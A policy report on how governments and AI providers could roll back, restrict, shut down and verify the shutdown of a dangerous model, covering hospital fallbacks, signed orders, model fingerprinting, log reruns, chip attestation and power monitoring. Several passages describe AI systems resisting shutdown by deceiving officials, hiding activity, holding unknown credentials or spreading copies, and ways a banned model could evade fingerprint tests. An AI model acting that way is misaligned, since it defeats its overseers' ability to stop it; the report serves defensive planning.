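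OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so a one-day rollback was quick for that scale. But some users kept using the faulty version while the rollback was under way. That was tolerable for a chatbot that flattered people. If a model were helping criminals attack hospitals, the provider would do better to shut it down first and then restore the older version, even though everyone would lose the service in between.

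### Keeping an older model ready

Storing an old model is cheap, but running it for millions of people takes many chips, and most of a provider's chips are in use for newer models.

A provider might use 10,000 chips to serve its new model and keep 1,000 more running the old one. If each chip can serve the same number of people with either model, the old model can immediately handle a tenth of the traffic. To serve the rest, the provider has to take the new model off its chips in batches, load the old one, check that it works and reconnect the machines. It could keep a full set of spare chips to avoid the wait, but that would double its costs. A more affordable plan is to reserve enough capacity for hospitals and other critical users and have everyone else queue.

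Customers' own software can also complicate a rollback. ChatGPT users got the earlier GPT-4o without doing anything, but many deployers specify an exact model version in their software because they have tested their product with it. If the provider withdraws that version, it can return an error, which breaks the product, or redirect requests without notice to the older model, which may answer in a format the product cannot read. If a deployer has fine-tuned the new model, its customised version may have the same fault, and the older model lacks the customisation.

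A rollback fixes only faults that the older model does not have. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had introduced or worsened sycophancy, so rolling it back helped. But the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the earlier version may have had a milder form of it.

A rollback would have helped less with Fable 5, because the other models Anthropic tested could write the same attack demonstration. A weaker model would still have limited the damage from a broader jailbreak.

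Older models may also have weaknesses that the provider has fixed in newer ones. The provider can reduce this risk by running the old weights behind its newest filters, but it has to test the combination beforehand. It also has to check whether the old model has the reported fault before switching. This check takes minutes with a reproducible example but may be impossible with only a vague warning.

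### What CrowdStrike could not call back

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the security software on its customers' Windows computers. The company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes, the update crashed about 8.5 million devices, by Microsoft's estimate. This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but hospitals and airlines were among the organisations disrupted, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

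Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others kept crashing before they could download the correction, so somebody had to apply a workaround on the machines themselves (CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts*). By 29 July, ten days after the withdrawal, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were back in contact with CrowdStrike (CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024)).

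A provider that runs a chatbot on its own machines has an easier job, because its customers have nothing to repair. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o without touching anyone's phone or computer. Agents bring back the CrowdStrike problem because they change other people's systems. If a faulty agent has deleted files or changed passwords at a thousand companies, a rollback prevents further damage, but each company must still find and undo the existing damage, using backups and a record of the agent's actions.

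CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on its main software, and cautious ones did so to avoid new faults. This did not protect them from the faulty file, because CrowdStrike sent files of that type to everyone at once to respond quickly to new threats. An AI deployer that stays on one version of a model may be exposed in the same way if the provider can still change the filters around the model.

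An emergency filter is a rapid change that reaches every customer. CrowdStrike had an automated check for bad updates, but a bug in the check let a faulty one through. The company promised to release such updates gradually, starting with a small group. An AI provider could likewise try a new filter on 1 per cent of its traffic for ten minutes, which might reveal that it was blocking doctors' questions about infections before it was applied to everyone. That delay may be too long if an attack is under way.

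### Fallback for hospitals and other critical users

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers and customers agree in advance on what will replace a model wherever an interruption could be dangerous. They suggest keeping approved customers connected, moving them to an earlier model, or falling back on ordinary software or human staff.

The right choice depends on both the task and the fault. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes can have doctors read the notes themselves for a day, but one that uses it to sort emergency calls needs a replacement within seconds. Keeping the hospital connected is reasonable when the danger comes from criminals elsewhere misusing the model, but not when the model underestimates the symptoms of a stroke.

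Attackers can also gain access through approved accounts. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, people use a leaked model to develop attacks that defeat the filters on a more advanced one. The advanced model's provider decides against keeping access for approved customers, because the attackers could hack into their accounts. It withdraws the model from everyone and helps customers move to less capable systems or human operators, starting with safety-critical customers.

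Another company's model is a useful fallback if the hospital has already tested it and arranged access. The hospital's software could switch to it automatically after receiving an error, but it should alert staff to the switch because the second model may make different mistakes. The second provider may not have enough capacity if thousands of other customers switch at the same time. Having staff do the work instead avoids this problem, but enough of them must be on duty and they must still know how to do it. A hospital can test whether they can take over by turning the model off for an hour on a quiet afternoon.

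The provider has to know whom to help. It can easily find a hospital that has its own account, but it may not know about one that buys its call-sorting software from another company. That company would have to pass on the warning or tell the provider beforehand which of its customers are critical. In the scenario with the hourly limits, the provider contacts safety-critical customers that were missing from its list to discuss alternatives, but it would do better to identify them before an emergency.

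If the danger allows, the provider can move critical users to their fallback before shutting the model down for everyone. If it has to shut the model down immediately, those users must be able to manage without notice. O'Brien and colleagues add that in some areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, it may be safer to limit the role of AI from the start than to rely on a fallback. A hospital might reach the same conclusion about any task it could not continue for an hour without the model.

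## Legal and organisational preparation for an order

Even if a provider can restrict a model within minutes, issuing and carrying out an order to do so may take a day. Officials first have to agree that the danger is serious enough, find somebody with the power to sign the order, and reach somebody at the company with the power to act on it. The company's lawyers may then ask who will pay if customers sue. Governments and providers could settle most of this before a crisis, but studies and exercises suggest that much of this work remains.

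### What preparedness studies recommend

RAND, an American research organisation, studied how governments and developers would handle a loss of control of AI systems. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' published safety frameworks also differ on when to escalate a problem. Delay matters because containment may fail once an AI system has gained significant control over resources.

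Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. Developers should write escalation procedures, practise them regularly, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. Governments should consider making companies report risks and incidents, and should protect employees who raise concerns.

This advice covers loss of control but not criminals who use a model that follows their instructions, as in the hospital attacks. A government needs a procedure that works for both, because in the first hours it may not know which it is facing. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also separates incidents in which people could regain control at extreme cost from those in which they never could. An order can help only in the first case. For the second, Gruetzemacher recommends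 investing now in limiting what an AI system could attack.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes playbooks, or step-by-step response plans, that differ by role. A deployer may need to disable an application, while a provider may need to revoke access or return to an earlier model. The victim of an attack needs guidance on tracing it and working with the police.

The US government has started on such guidance. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help bring AI into the work of incident response teams. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, describes two planned projects. One would update cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI systems, and the other would produce recommendations on misuse and malfunction, which would cover the hospital attacks. At the same workshop, the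 Frontier Model Forum warned in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) against assuming that a duty to report incidents can replace the ability to respond to them.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 includes AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

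### What the exercises found

RAND has also run simulated crises with officials. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that began in spring 2025. Participants played senior American officials advising the president after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and power and water systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

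Participants in all four exercises wanted to shut down the riskiest systems but doubted that the government could. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to coordinate a shutdown with the companies that made them. They also disagreed about how to respond until they knew who the attacker was, since an attack by China would call for confronting China, while an attack by a rogue AI would call for working with China. They therefore looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Restricting a model could be another such measure, if the law lets officials order it before they have identified the attacker.

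Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts. The systems the participants wanted to stop were mostly robots and industrial controls, so the exercises are only indirect evidence about orders to AI providers.

A later series of exercises came closer to the hospital case. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so it would have to admit its own failure if it acted against the company.

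Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding. They had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Their priorities included thresholds agreed in advance, their own technical experts, and a regular flow of information from developers. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement to obtain that information.

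CISA has run two exercises on AI security incidents with companies and foreign partners, according to its page on the *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. The first, in June 2024, lasted four hours and involved more than 50 experts.

AI companies hold exercises too. OpenAI told Curi (2026) that its teams work through a range of scenarios. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi's article, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that the industry's planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe focuses mainly on educating members of Congress.

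Participants in the RAND exercises played only the government, so nobody had to deliver an order to a provider or time its response. On a quiet weekend, a government could cheaply test delivery and response time by sending a provider a practice order to restrict a single test account.

### Who signs and who answers

The draft AI Kill Switch Act requires the secretary of homeland security to consult two officials, either of whom may be hard to reach, for example on a weekend flight. The draft names no deputies and sets no time limit for the consultation. Congress could name a deputy for each official and let the secretary proceed if either of the two has not replied within half an hour.

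Providers also need deputies. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a security team that works around the clock and a written plan for when the company's leaders are unavailable. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a model begins to hijack other users' requests between 1am and 2am. By 5am, the security team has concluded that somebody or something has hacked the requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

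The provider's contact on duty needs the authority to apply at least a temporary restriction, because an order would stall if that person could only take a message. But each additional person with that authority is someone else an attacker could deceive or bribe, so a provider might let one employee block an account and require two to shut down a model.

### Proving that an order is genuine

An email or telephone call is poor proof that an order is genuine, because an attacker can take over an official's email account, and AI can now imitate an official's voice. A digital signature is much harder to forge. The government signs the order with a secret key, and the provider checks the signature with a matching public key that it received in advance. The check shows that someone with the secret key signed the order and that nobody has altered it since.

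Someone could steal the secret key, so the provider should also call the government back, using a number from its own records and never one printed in the order. American mobile carriers have a similar central check under Standard Operating Procedure 303. Each order also needs a serial number and a time, or an attacker could resend an old one. An instruction to restore a model needs the same checks, since criminals might want the model back.

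The model might interfere with a shutdown order. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, warn that a capable system could compromise the computers that carry the order or deceive the people who would issue it. Participants in one of the American exercises raised a similar worry about telephone and internet networks. Governments and providers therefore need a backup channel that does not depend on the provider's own systems, such as satellite phones and printed codes.

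### Templates and a minimum of evidence

Officials who write an order from scratch in a crisis may leave out something important. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, for example, did not explain what the company had to fix. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that ready-made crisis tools let states act quickly. Officials could prepare a form for each level of model restriction. The evidence and time limits below are illustrative.

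| Order | Details to fill in | Minimum evidence | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block accounts | Account names or keys | Records linking them to the danger | 14 days |
| Restrict an ability | The ability, and who may keep it | An example the provider can reproduce, or several similar attacks | 7 days |
| Roll back | Faulty version and its replacement | Signs that the older version lacks the fault | 7 days |
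| Shut down | Model, versions and hosts | Serious danger that a narrower order would not stop | 3 days |

Every form would also need a short statement of what happened, how confident officials are, and why a milder measure would not be enough. If the evidence is secret, officials could send a summary at once and show the rest to the provider's employees who have security clearances. The provider could then point out a mistake or suggest a quicker remedy before disrupting service for millions of users.

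Officials planning for a loss of control could draw on the severity scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in public use, and level 3 covers a consistent pattern across different deployments. Level 4 includes measurable harm, and at level 5 the means of control have failed. A government might demand better monitoring at level 2 and a restriction at level 3. But waiting for a pattern could be disastrous if the first incident was severe, so officials should be able to skip levels.

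### Contracts, liability and cost

A provider that promises customers 99.9 per cent availability can be offline for only about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, so almost any shutdown would break that promise. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies, and contract terms that permit sudden restrictions and require fallback plans. TechTarget advises corporate customers to consider such interventions in their contracts even before any law requires it.

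The provider also needs terms that bind cloud hosts and companies that run its model privately. In a scenario from Colgan and colleagues, a firm licenses a model, adapts it for hacking and runs it on rented machines, and the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted model. A clause requiring the firm to stop on notice would let the developer go to court if the firm refused, though the developer still could not shut the model down itself.

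Commercial contracts often excuse an interruption caused by a government order, but they may not excuse one that the provider agreed to at officials' request. A provider therefore has a reason to wait for a formal order even when it accepts that officials are right, and waiting delays the response.

Congress could remove much of this worry by protecting companies that obey. The Defense Production Act already shields a company from damages for complying with an order issued under it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft of the AI Kill Switch Act has no such clause. It directs the department to consider a company's good faith when setting a fine, and it excuses minor violations that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering them, but neither provision would stop a customer from suing. Any protection should cover only what the order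 required, so that a hospital, for example, could still sue a provider that negligently released a faulty model or failed to pass on a warning.

Somebody also has to bear the cost of a shutdown. If a provider earns $10 million a day from a model, it would lose $180 million in sales, before any refunds, in a shutdown of 18 days, about as long as the one in June. O'Brien and colleagues suggest settling refund terms before deployment so that the expense does not discourage a company from acting. Individual subscribers might receive credit towards future use, and businesses money for their losses.

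The draft bill does not compensate anyone for losses caused by an order. Officials would have less reason to avoid mistakes if the government never paid, but paying every time would reward companies for releasing dangerous models. A reasonable compromise would leave the loss with the provider when its model was at fault and make the government pay when a reviewer found that the order had no reasonable basis.

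### Records, expiry and the way back

The draft bill requires providers to preserve evidence, but many delete records automatically, so they need a way to pause deletion at once. They may also have to delete customers' conversations promptly, either because they promised to or because privacy law requires it. An order should therefore specify which records to keep, for how long, and who may read them.

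Investigators also have to know that nobody has tampered with the evidence. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) lists nine topics for a company's response policy, including instructions on chain of custody, a record of everyone who has handled the evidence. A provider can also calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights when it shuts a model down. If anyone later changes the weights, the fingerprint will no longer match.

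An expiry date makes officials review the evidence again, but a dangerous model should not return because someone forgot to renew an order. When an order lapses, the provider should therefore be allowed, but not required, to restore the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that contracts penalising each further day offline could still push a company to bring back a dangerous model.

The order should also set out how the restriction can end. It could specify the fault, the test that would show the fault has been fixed, who will run the test, and a deadline for officials to respond to the results. O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing before a model returns, ideally involving outsiders, and an extremely high bar for restoring a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe.

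The COVID-19 vaccine trials have been cited as a possible guide. Companies paused trials when a participant fell ill, independent safety boards investigated and recommended what to do next, and regulators reviewed the recommendation. Regulators in five countries had to agree before AstraZeneca could resume one of its trials. If several countries ordered a provider to restrict a model, it could likewise need approval from each of them to restore it, unless they had agreed to accept each other's tests.

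### A Saturday, hour by hour

Suppose criminals are attacking hospitals in a country whose law allows orders against an imminent threat. At 8am on a Saturday, one hospital reports a program on its servers that requests attack code from a popular model and runs it. The criminals are using hundreds of stolen accounts, so blocking the accounts one at a time would take too long. Officials want the provider to switch off the model's hacking abilities for everyone except approved security teams.

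The table compares a government and provider that have prepared nothing with a pair that has made the preparations above. The times are illustrative.

| Step | Unprepared | Prepared | Kind of delay | Preparation that shortens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the program uses the model | 08:00–10:00 | 08:00–09:00 | Technical | Government experts with access to the model |
| Decide whether the threat justifies an order | 10:00–13:00 | 09:00–09:30 | Legal | Agreed threshold and minimum evidence |
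| Find an official who can sign | 13:00–15:00 | 09:30–09:45 | Organisational | Named authority and deputy |
| Write the order | 15:00–17:00 | 09:45–10:00 | Legal | Template |
| Reach someone at the provider who can act | 17:00–20:00 | 10:00–10:15 | Organisational | Contact on duty at all hours |
| Check that the order is genuine | 20:00–21:00 | 10:15–10:30 | Organisational | Digital signature and call-back number |
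| Check contracts and legal risks | 21:00–23:00 | 10:30–10:45 | Legal | Emergency contract terms and liability protection |
| Decide which security teams keep access | 23:00–01:00 | 10:45–11:15 | Organisational | List of approved users |
| Apply the restriction on every server and cloud | 01:00–03:00 | 11:15–11:45 | Technical | Tested controls that also cover cloud hosts |
| Confirm the restriction | 03:00–04:00 | 11:45–12:00 | Technical | Agreed tests and records |

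The unprepared pair finishes at 4am on Sunday, after 20 hours, and the prepared pair finishes at noon on Saturday. Legal and organisational delays account for 15 of the 20 hours. These figures are invented, but the five hours the unprepared provider spends authenticating the order, checking its legal position and applying the restriction is slightly longer than Anthropic took to withdraw its models in June. Anthropic cut off everyone, so it did not have to decide which customers could keep access.

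Faster engineering alone would not help much. Even if the unprepared provider could apply the restriction as quickly as OpenAI's 35-second halt for research jobs, it would still finish at about 2am.

Some of the work can also overlap. At 8:30am, officials could warn the provider's contact that an order might be coming and ask the company to stop deleting records. The provider could start checking its list of security teams while officials examine the program. Officials should not skip that examination to save an hour, because an order against the wrong model would inconvenience its users and leave the attackers free to continue.

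## Verifying that a model has been restricted

In the hospital example, the prepared government allows 15 minutes to confirm that the provider has obeyed. In that time, it can send the model some requests and see them fail, but a provider that wanted to keep the model running could easily pass this check. After ordering a shutdown, an authority may need evidence for three separate claims.

The simplest claim to check is that customers who request the model by name get an error. The authority may also need to know that the model is not available elsewhere, such as on a cloud host's own service or in a private installation. It may also need to confirm that the provider is not serving the model under another name or letting its own staff use it. Each of these claims is harder to check than the one before, because an inspector can test a known name directly but has to search for a model whose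 location or name is unknown. Checks on the provider will not find copies held by others.

Researchers developed most of the methods below for other purposes, such as catching companies that sell a cheap model as an expensive one or enforcing future treaties on AI. The table lists them from least to most intrusive, with rough estimates of how long each would take.

| Method | What it can show | Time needed | Status |
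|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | A named person vouches for the shutdown | Minutes to hours | In use for cyber directives |
| Outside queries | The model's name returns an error for the accounts tested | Minutes | Anyone can do this now |
| Identity tests | Which model probably wrote a set of answers | About an hour, if reference data is ready | Researchers use them on public services |
| Usage logs | Which model the provider recorded for each request | Hours to days | Logs exist; methods for checking them are experimental |
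| On-site inspection | What is running at a known site | Days | Some legal powers exist; surprise inspections of AI sites are proposed |
| Signed chip reports | Which software started on a particular machine | Seconds, after months of preparation | In commercial use for security; proposed for AI rules |
| Network and power monitoring | Whether undeclared work is running or sending out results | Seconds to days, after installation | Designs and small experiments |

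### Statements and simple queries

A signed statement is the only quick evidence that covers all three claims, including use by the provider's own staff. It works best if the law punishes false statements, which gives the signer a reason to check first. But the signer may lie, or may not know that a research team is still running the model. The authority can reduce honest mistakes by asking for a list of every host, region and internal team that had the model, with the name of whoever checked each one.

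In executive order N-9-26, California asked agencies how to place independent verifiers inside AI laboratories, partly because of concern about developers vouching for themselves, according to Mills's *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (2026). The licensed auditors that the state's expert panel later proposed could serve as these verifiers.

Officials can check within minutes whether a model is still available by sending requests to it by name. They should test each cloud host separately, since an error from Anthropic's own service, for example, doesn't show that the model is unavailable on Amazon Bedrock. They should also use accounts that the provider cannot link to the government, because otherwise the provider could block the officials and keep serving everyone else.

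A model's name can also make a compliant provider appear to have broken an order. Some resellers, known as shadow APIs, claim to offer access to well-known models without the official service's regional limits. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three of them and found that they failed 45.83 per cent of its identity tests. After a shutdown, a reseller might keep advertising the model while serving a different one. Officials would need to identify the model actually being served before accusing the provider of non-compliance.

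### Recognising a model by its answers

A language model asked for a random number between 1 and 100 returns some numbers far more often than others, and which numbers these are varies from model to model. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used this pattern to fingerprint 165 models by asking questions with one-word answers in four languages, for about 21 cents per model. With roughly 120 answers, the test wrongly rejected 10.6 per cent of genuine models and wrongly accepted the same share of impostors. A longer version reduced both error rates to 7.3 per cent.

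Bruckner also found that one company's flagship model, sold under its own brand, gave answers indistinguishable from those of an open-weight Qwen model. A similar test could expose a banned model sold under a new name. However, Bruckner had to leave out models whose hidden reasoning cannot be switched off, so the method may not work on some of the most advanced models.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calculates how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it, then counts the extremely surprising ones. Honest hosts run the same model with different settings, which also changes its answers, so the method first adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch. A test of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes of computing on one chip, but the inspector needs a copy of the claimed model's weights.

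When a model from another developer wrote a tenth of the answers, this test detected it almost every time. It was much less reliable with the previous release of the same model, which it detected through one outside host 33 per cent of the time with short answers and 69 per cent with long ones. When the older release ran on its developer's own platform and gave long answers, the test almost never detected it, even when it wrote a quarter of the answers. This makes the test less useful for checking a rollback, where the two models are likely to be closely related.

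Both methods need reference data, which officials cannot collect from a model that is already offline. They could gather it during testing before release, or have the provider keep one isolated copy for comparison.

A dishonest provider could also recognise the test questions and send them to a permitted model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Retraining might disguise a banned model better. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites work showing that a company can train a weak model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, and a provider could similarly try to train a banned model so that it loses its fingerprint.

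### How many queries are enough

Suppose a provider says it has moved everyone to a replacement, but a share *f* of requests still reaches the old model. The probability that *n* independent random queries all miss the old model is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. A 95 per cent chance of catching it requires roughly 3/*f* queries.

| Share of requests reaching the old model | Queries for 95% confidence | Queries for 99% confidence |
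|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At Anthropic's first-tier limit of 50 requests a minute, a tester can send 3,000 queries in an hour. Finding no trace of the old model in them does not prove that it is off, because it could still be answering just below 0.1 per cent of requests. On a service that handles 100 million requests a day, that is almost 100,000 requests.

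The calculation assumes the inspector can recognise the old model from a single answer. Zhang and colleagues allow for less distinctive answers by dividing the number of queries by *q*, the fraction of the old model's answers that identify it. If one answer in five does so, finding a 0.1 per cent share takes about 15,000 queries instead of 3,000. Each answer could also cause a false alarm. If the test treats any suspicious answer as proof, keeping the overall risk of wrongly accusing an honest provider below 5 per cent requires that fewer than one in 300,000 of the replacement's answers look like the old model's.

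If the two models are so similar that hardly any single answer is distinctive, the inspector has to look for a small shift across all the answers. The number of queries needed then grows with 1/*f*² instead of 1/*f*. Detecting a share *f* of 0.1 per cent instead of 10 per cent would therefore take 10,000 times as many queries, rather than the 100 times needed when single answers are distinctive. Zhang and colleagues tested 272 pairings of commercial models and found 54 that were hard to tell apart, many of them pairs of closely related models.

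The formula also assumes that the provider routes requests at random. If the provider keeps the old model for one large customer, an inspector could send a million queries from other accounts and never reach that model. If the provider assigns each account permanently to one model, 3,000 queries from a single account count as only one test. The inspector would need 3,000 accounts, or a random sample of real customers' requests from the provider's records.

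### Checking the logs

A provider's logs can show which model handled each request, including requests from staff. The provider could falsify an entry, but an inspector can check it by running the request again. A model chooses its words partly with random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) reran recorded answers with the same seed on a trusted copy of the model, and more than 98 per cent of the tokens (word fragments) matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a compressed version of itself, so it should easily detect an answer from a different model.

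The inspector would need the recorded seeds and the permitted model's weights, so the provider would have to cooperate. The sampling formula applies here too. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if 0.1 per cent of records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

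Rerunning logged requests cannot reveal requests that the provider left out of the logs. An inspector could look for gaps by comparing the logs with customers' bills and the cloud hosts' records. Use by the provider's staff would be harder to find this way because they aren't billed.

### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors at a data centre can see which programs are running and compare a digital fingerprint of the weights with that of the banned model. A provider could defeat the comparison by changing a single weight, so inspectors should also send test prompts to the running model. A provider could also move the work elsewhere while the inspectors travelled, which is why proposals for AI treaties often include short-notice inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. The EU's July regulation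 already gives evaluators this kind of access, though not specifically to confirm a shutdown.

If inspectors still cannot tell what the chips are doing, one proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten describe is to power the chips off and continuously verify that they stay off. That would be convincing, but it would also stop every permitted model on the same machines.

Employees may be the best source on secret internal use, because they would see the model in their own tools. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. How well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. Secretly serving the model to thousands of customers would probably involve many engineers, whereas a small research team might keep quiet.

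### Reports from the chips

Some chips support attestation, which means they can produce a signed report on the software they are running. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. A remote inspector can check the signature without relying on the provider's word.

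According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the AI chip's own report identifies the chip's firmware and driver. These would be the same for almost any model, so to show which model was running, the measured software would also have to fingerprint the weights as it loaded them. The inspector must trust the manufacturer's keys, and the report does not show where the machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out.

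Someone with physical access to a machine may be able to steal the secrets that protect these systems. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks disclosed in 2025 that place a small device between a computer's memory and its socket, and states that there is no realistic prospect of a robust hardware fix in 2026. This is a particular problem for checking compliance with an order, because the party under suspicion may own the building and so have physical access to the machines.

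Attestation covers only the chips that report. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue receipts for all their work, which an inspector could add up to show that a group of chips had not done something forbidden. Checking a whole provider this way would require an inventory of every chip it could use.

### Watching cables and power

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world to record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data that passed through. The provider would store the data and produce any item the inspector chose, and the hash would show whether anyone had altered it. This would expose answers missing from the provider's logs, including those sent to staff outside the data centre. It would not directly reveal work whose results never left the building. The device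 is still a design, though they estimate a small team could build a demonstration in a few months.

Power use reveals less about which model is running. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used the power draw of a single chip to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded a chip's normal inference and idle periods, then looked for departures from that pattern. This method detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds.

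The monitor's weakness was its reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. An operator could corrupt the recording in the same way by secretly training a model while inspectors made it.

Total power use is also a poor measure of how much computation is taking place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that in the worst case a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of a machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format. Extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work, reduced the figure to 5.9 per cent in the most favourable case.

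*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes from simulations that a meter outside the operator's control could detect large training runs. But a deployed model that has been banned runs inference, as does its permitted replacement, and the simulations did not test whether power readings can distinguish one model's inference from another's. Power readings would help most if the order required the provider to stop all work on a group of machines, because those machines should then be nearly idle.

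### Why restrictions are harder to check than shutdowns

After a shutdown, any answer from the model is a violation. Under a restriction, the model is still supposed to answer some requests, so the inspector has to decide whether each answer was allowed. For example, if hospitals may keep using the model, finding it on a server doesn't show that the restriction was violated.

Filters are especially difficult to verify because even an honest provider's filter sometimes fails. Suppose an order requires a provider to block at least 99 per cent of requests for attack code. An inspector who allows no failures would have to see 299 test requests blocked in a row to show this with 95 per cent confidence. A filter that failed 0.5 per cent of the time, half the permitted rate, would pass that test only 22 per cent of the time. A test that used more requests and tolerated a few failures would be fairer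 but take longer.

The provider could also tune its filter to the test requests, or turn it on only for accounts it suspected belonged to inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be difficult to verify that such filters are running properly when the operator wants to cheat. Chip receipts could in principle show that a filter was active for each answer, but not that it worked.

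### Customer privacy and trade secrets

The strongest evidence is also the most sensitive. Logs may contain patients' notes or a company's unreleased code, and an inspector with access to the weights could leak them. A provider may have good reason to resist inspection, especially if the inspector works for a foreign government. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose secrets and concentrate power.

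Inspectors often don't need the text of conversations. The time, account number and model name of each request are enough to look for accounts that still reach the old model. A sealed facility could rerun the few records they need to check and report only whether the answers matched. The network device that Cankaya and colleagues propose fits this arrangement because the inspector receives only hashes and the provider can monitor the connection to confirm that nothing else gets out.

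Secure hardware could protect both the provider and the auditor during a test. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype in which the provider loads its model and the auditor loads its questions into a protected part of a computer, which then publishes a signed result. The prototype worked with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. A provider would still risk physical attacks on the hardware if it were in someone else's building.

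Cryptographic proofs could let a provider show which model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. Existing methods can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report cutting this to milliseconds by checking only a small random part of the calculation. Like a rerun, such a proof covers only the answers the provider submits.

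Officials can also save the most intrusive checks for cases of real doubt. On the Saturday of the hospital attacks, they could accept a signed statement and a round of queries by noon, run identity tests that afternoon, and ask for logs on Monday. They would need inspectors sooner if the attackers' programs were still getting answers from the model.

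## Stopping a model when its provider cannot or will not

A model may keep running after a shutdown order because the provider refuses to obey or because the model is on machines the provider does not control. Officials then need someone else to stop it, such as the data centre's operator, a network company or an electricity utility.

### Six steps from monitoring to the power supply

In their October 2026 paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues list the possible responses to an out-of-control AI system in order of escalation. They put cutting the electricity last because it is the least precise and most costly.

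| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud host | It holds passwords, tokens or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
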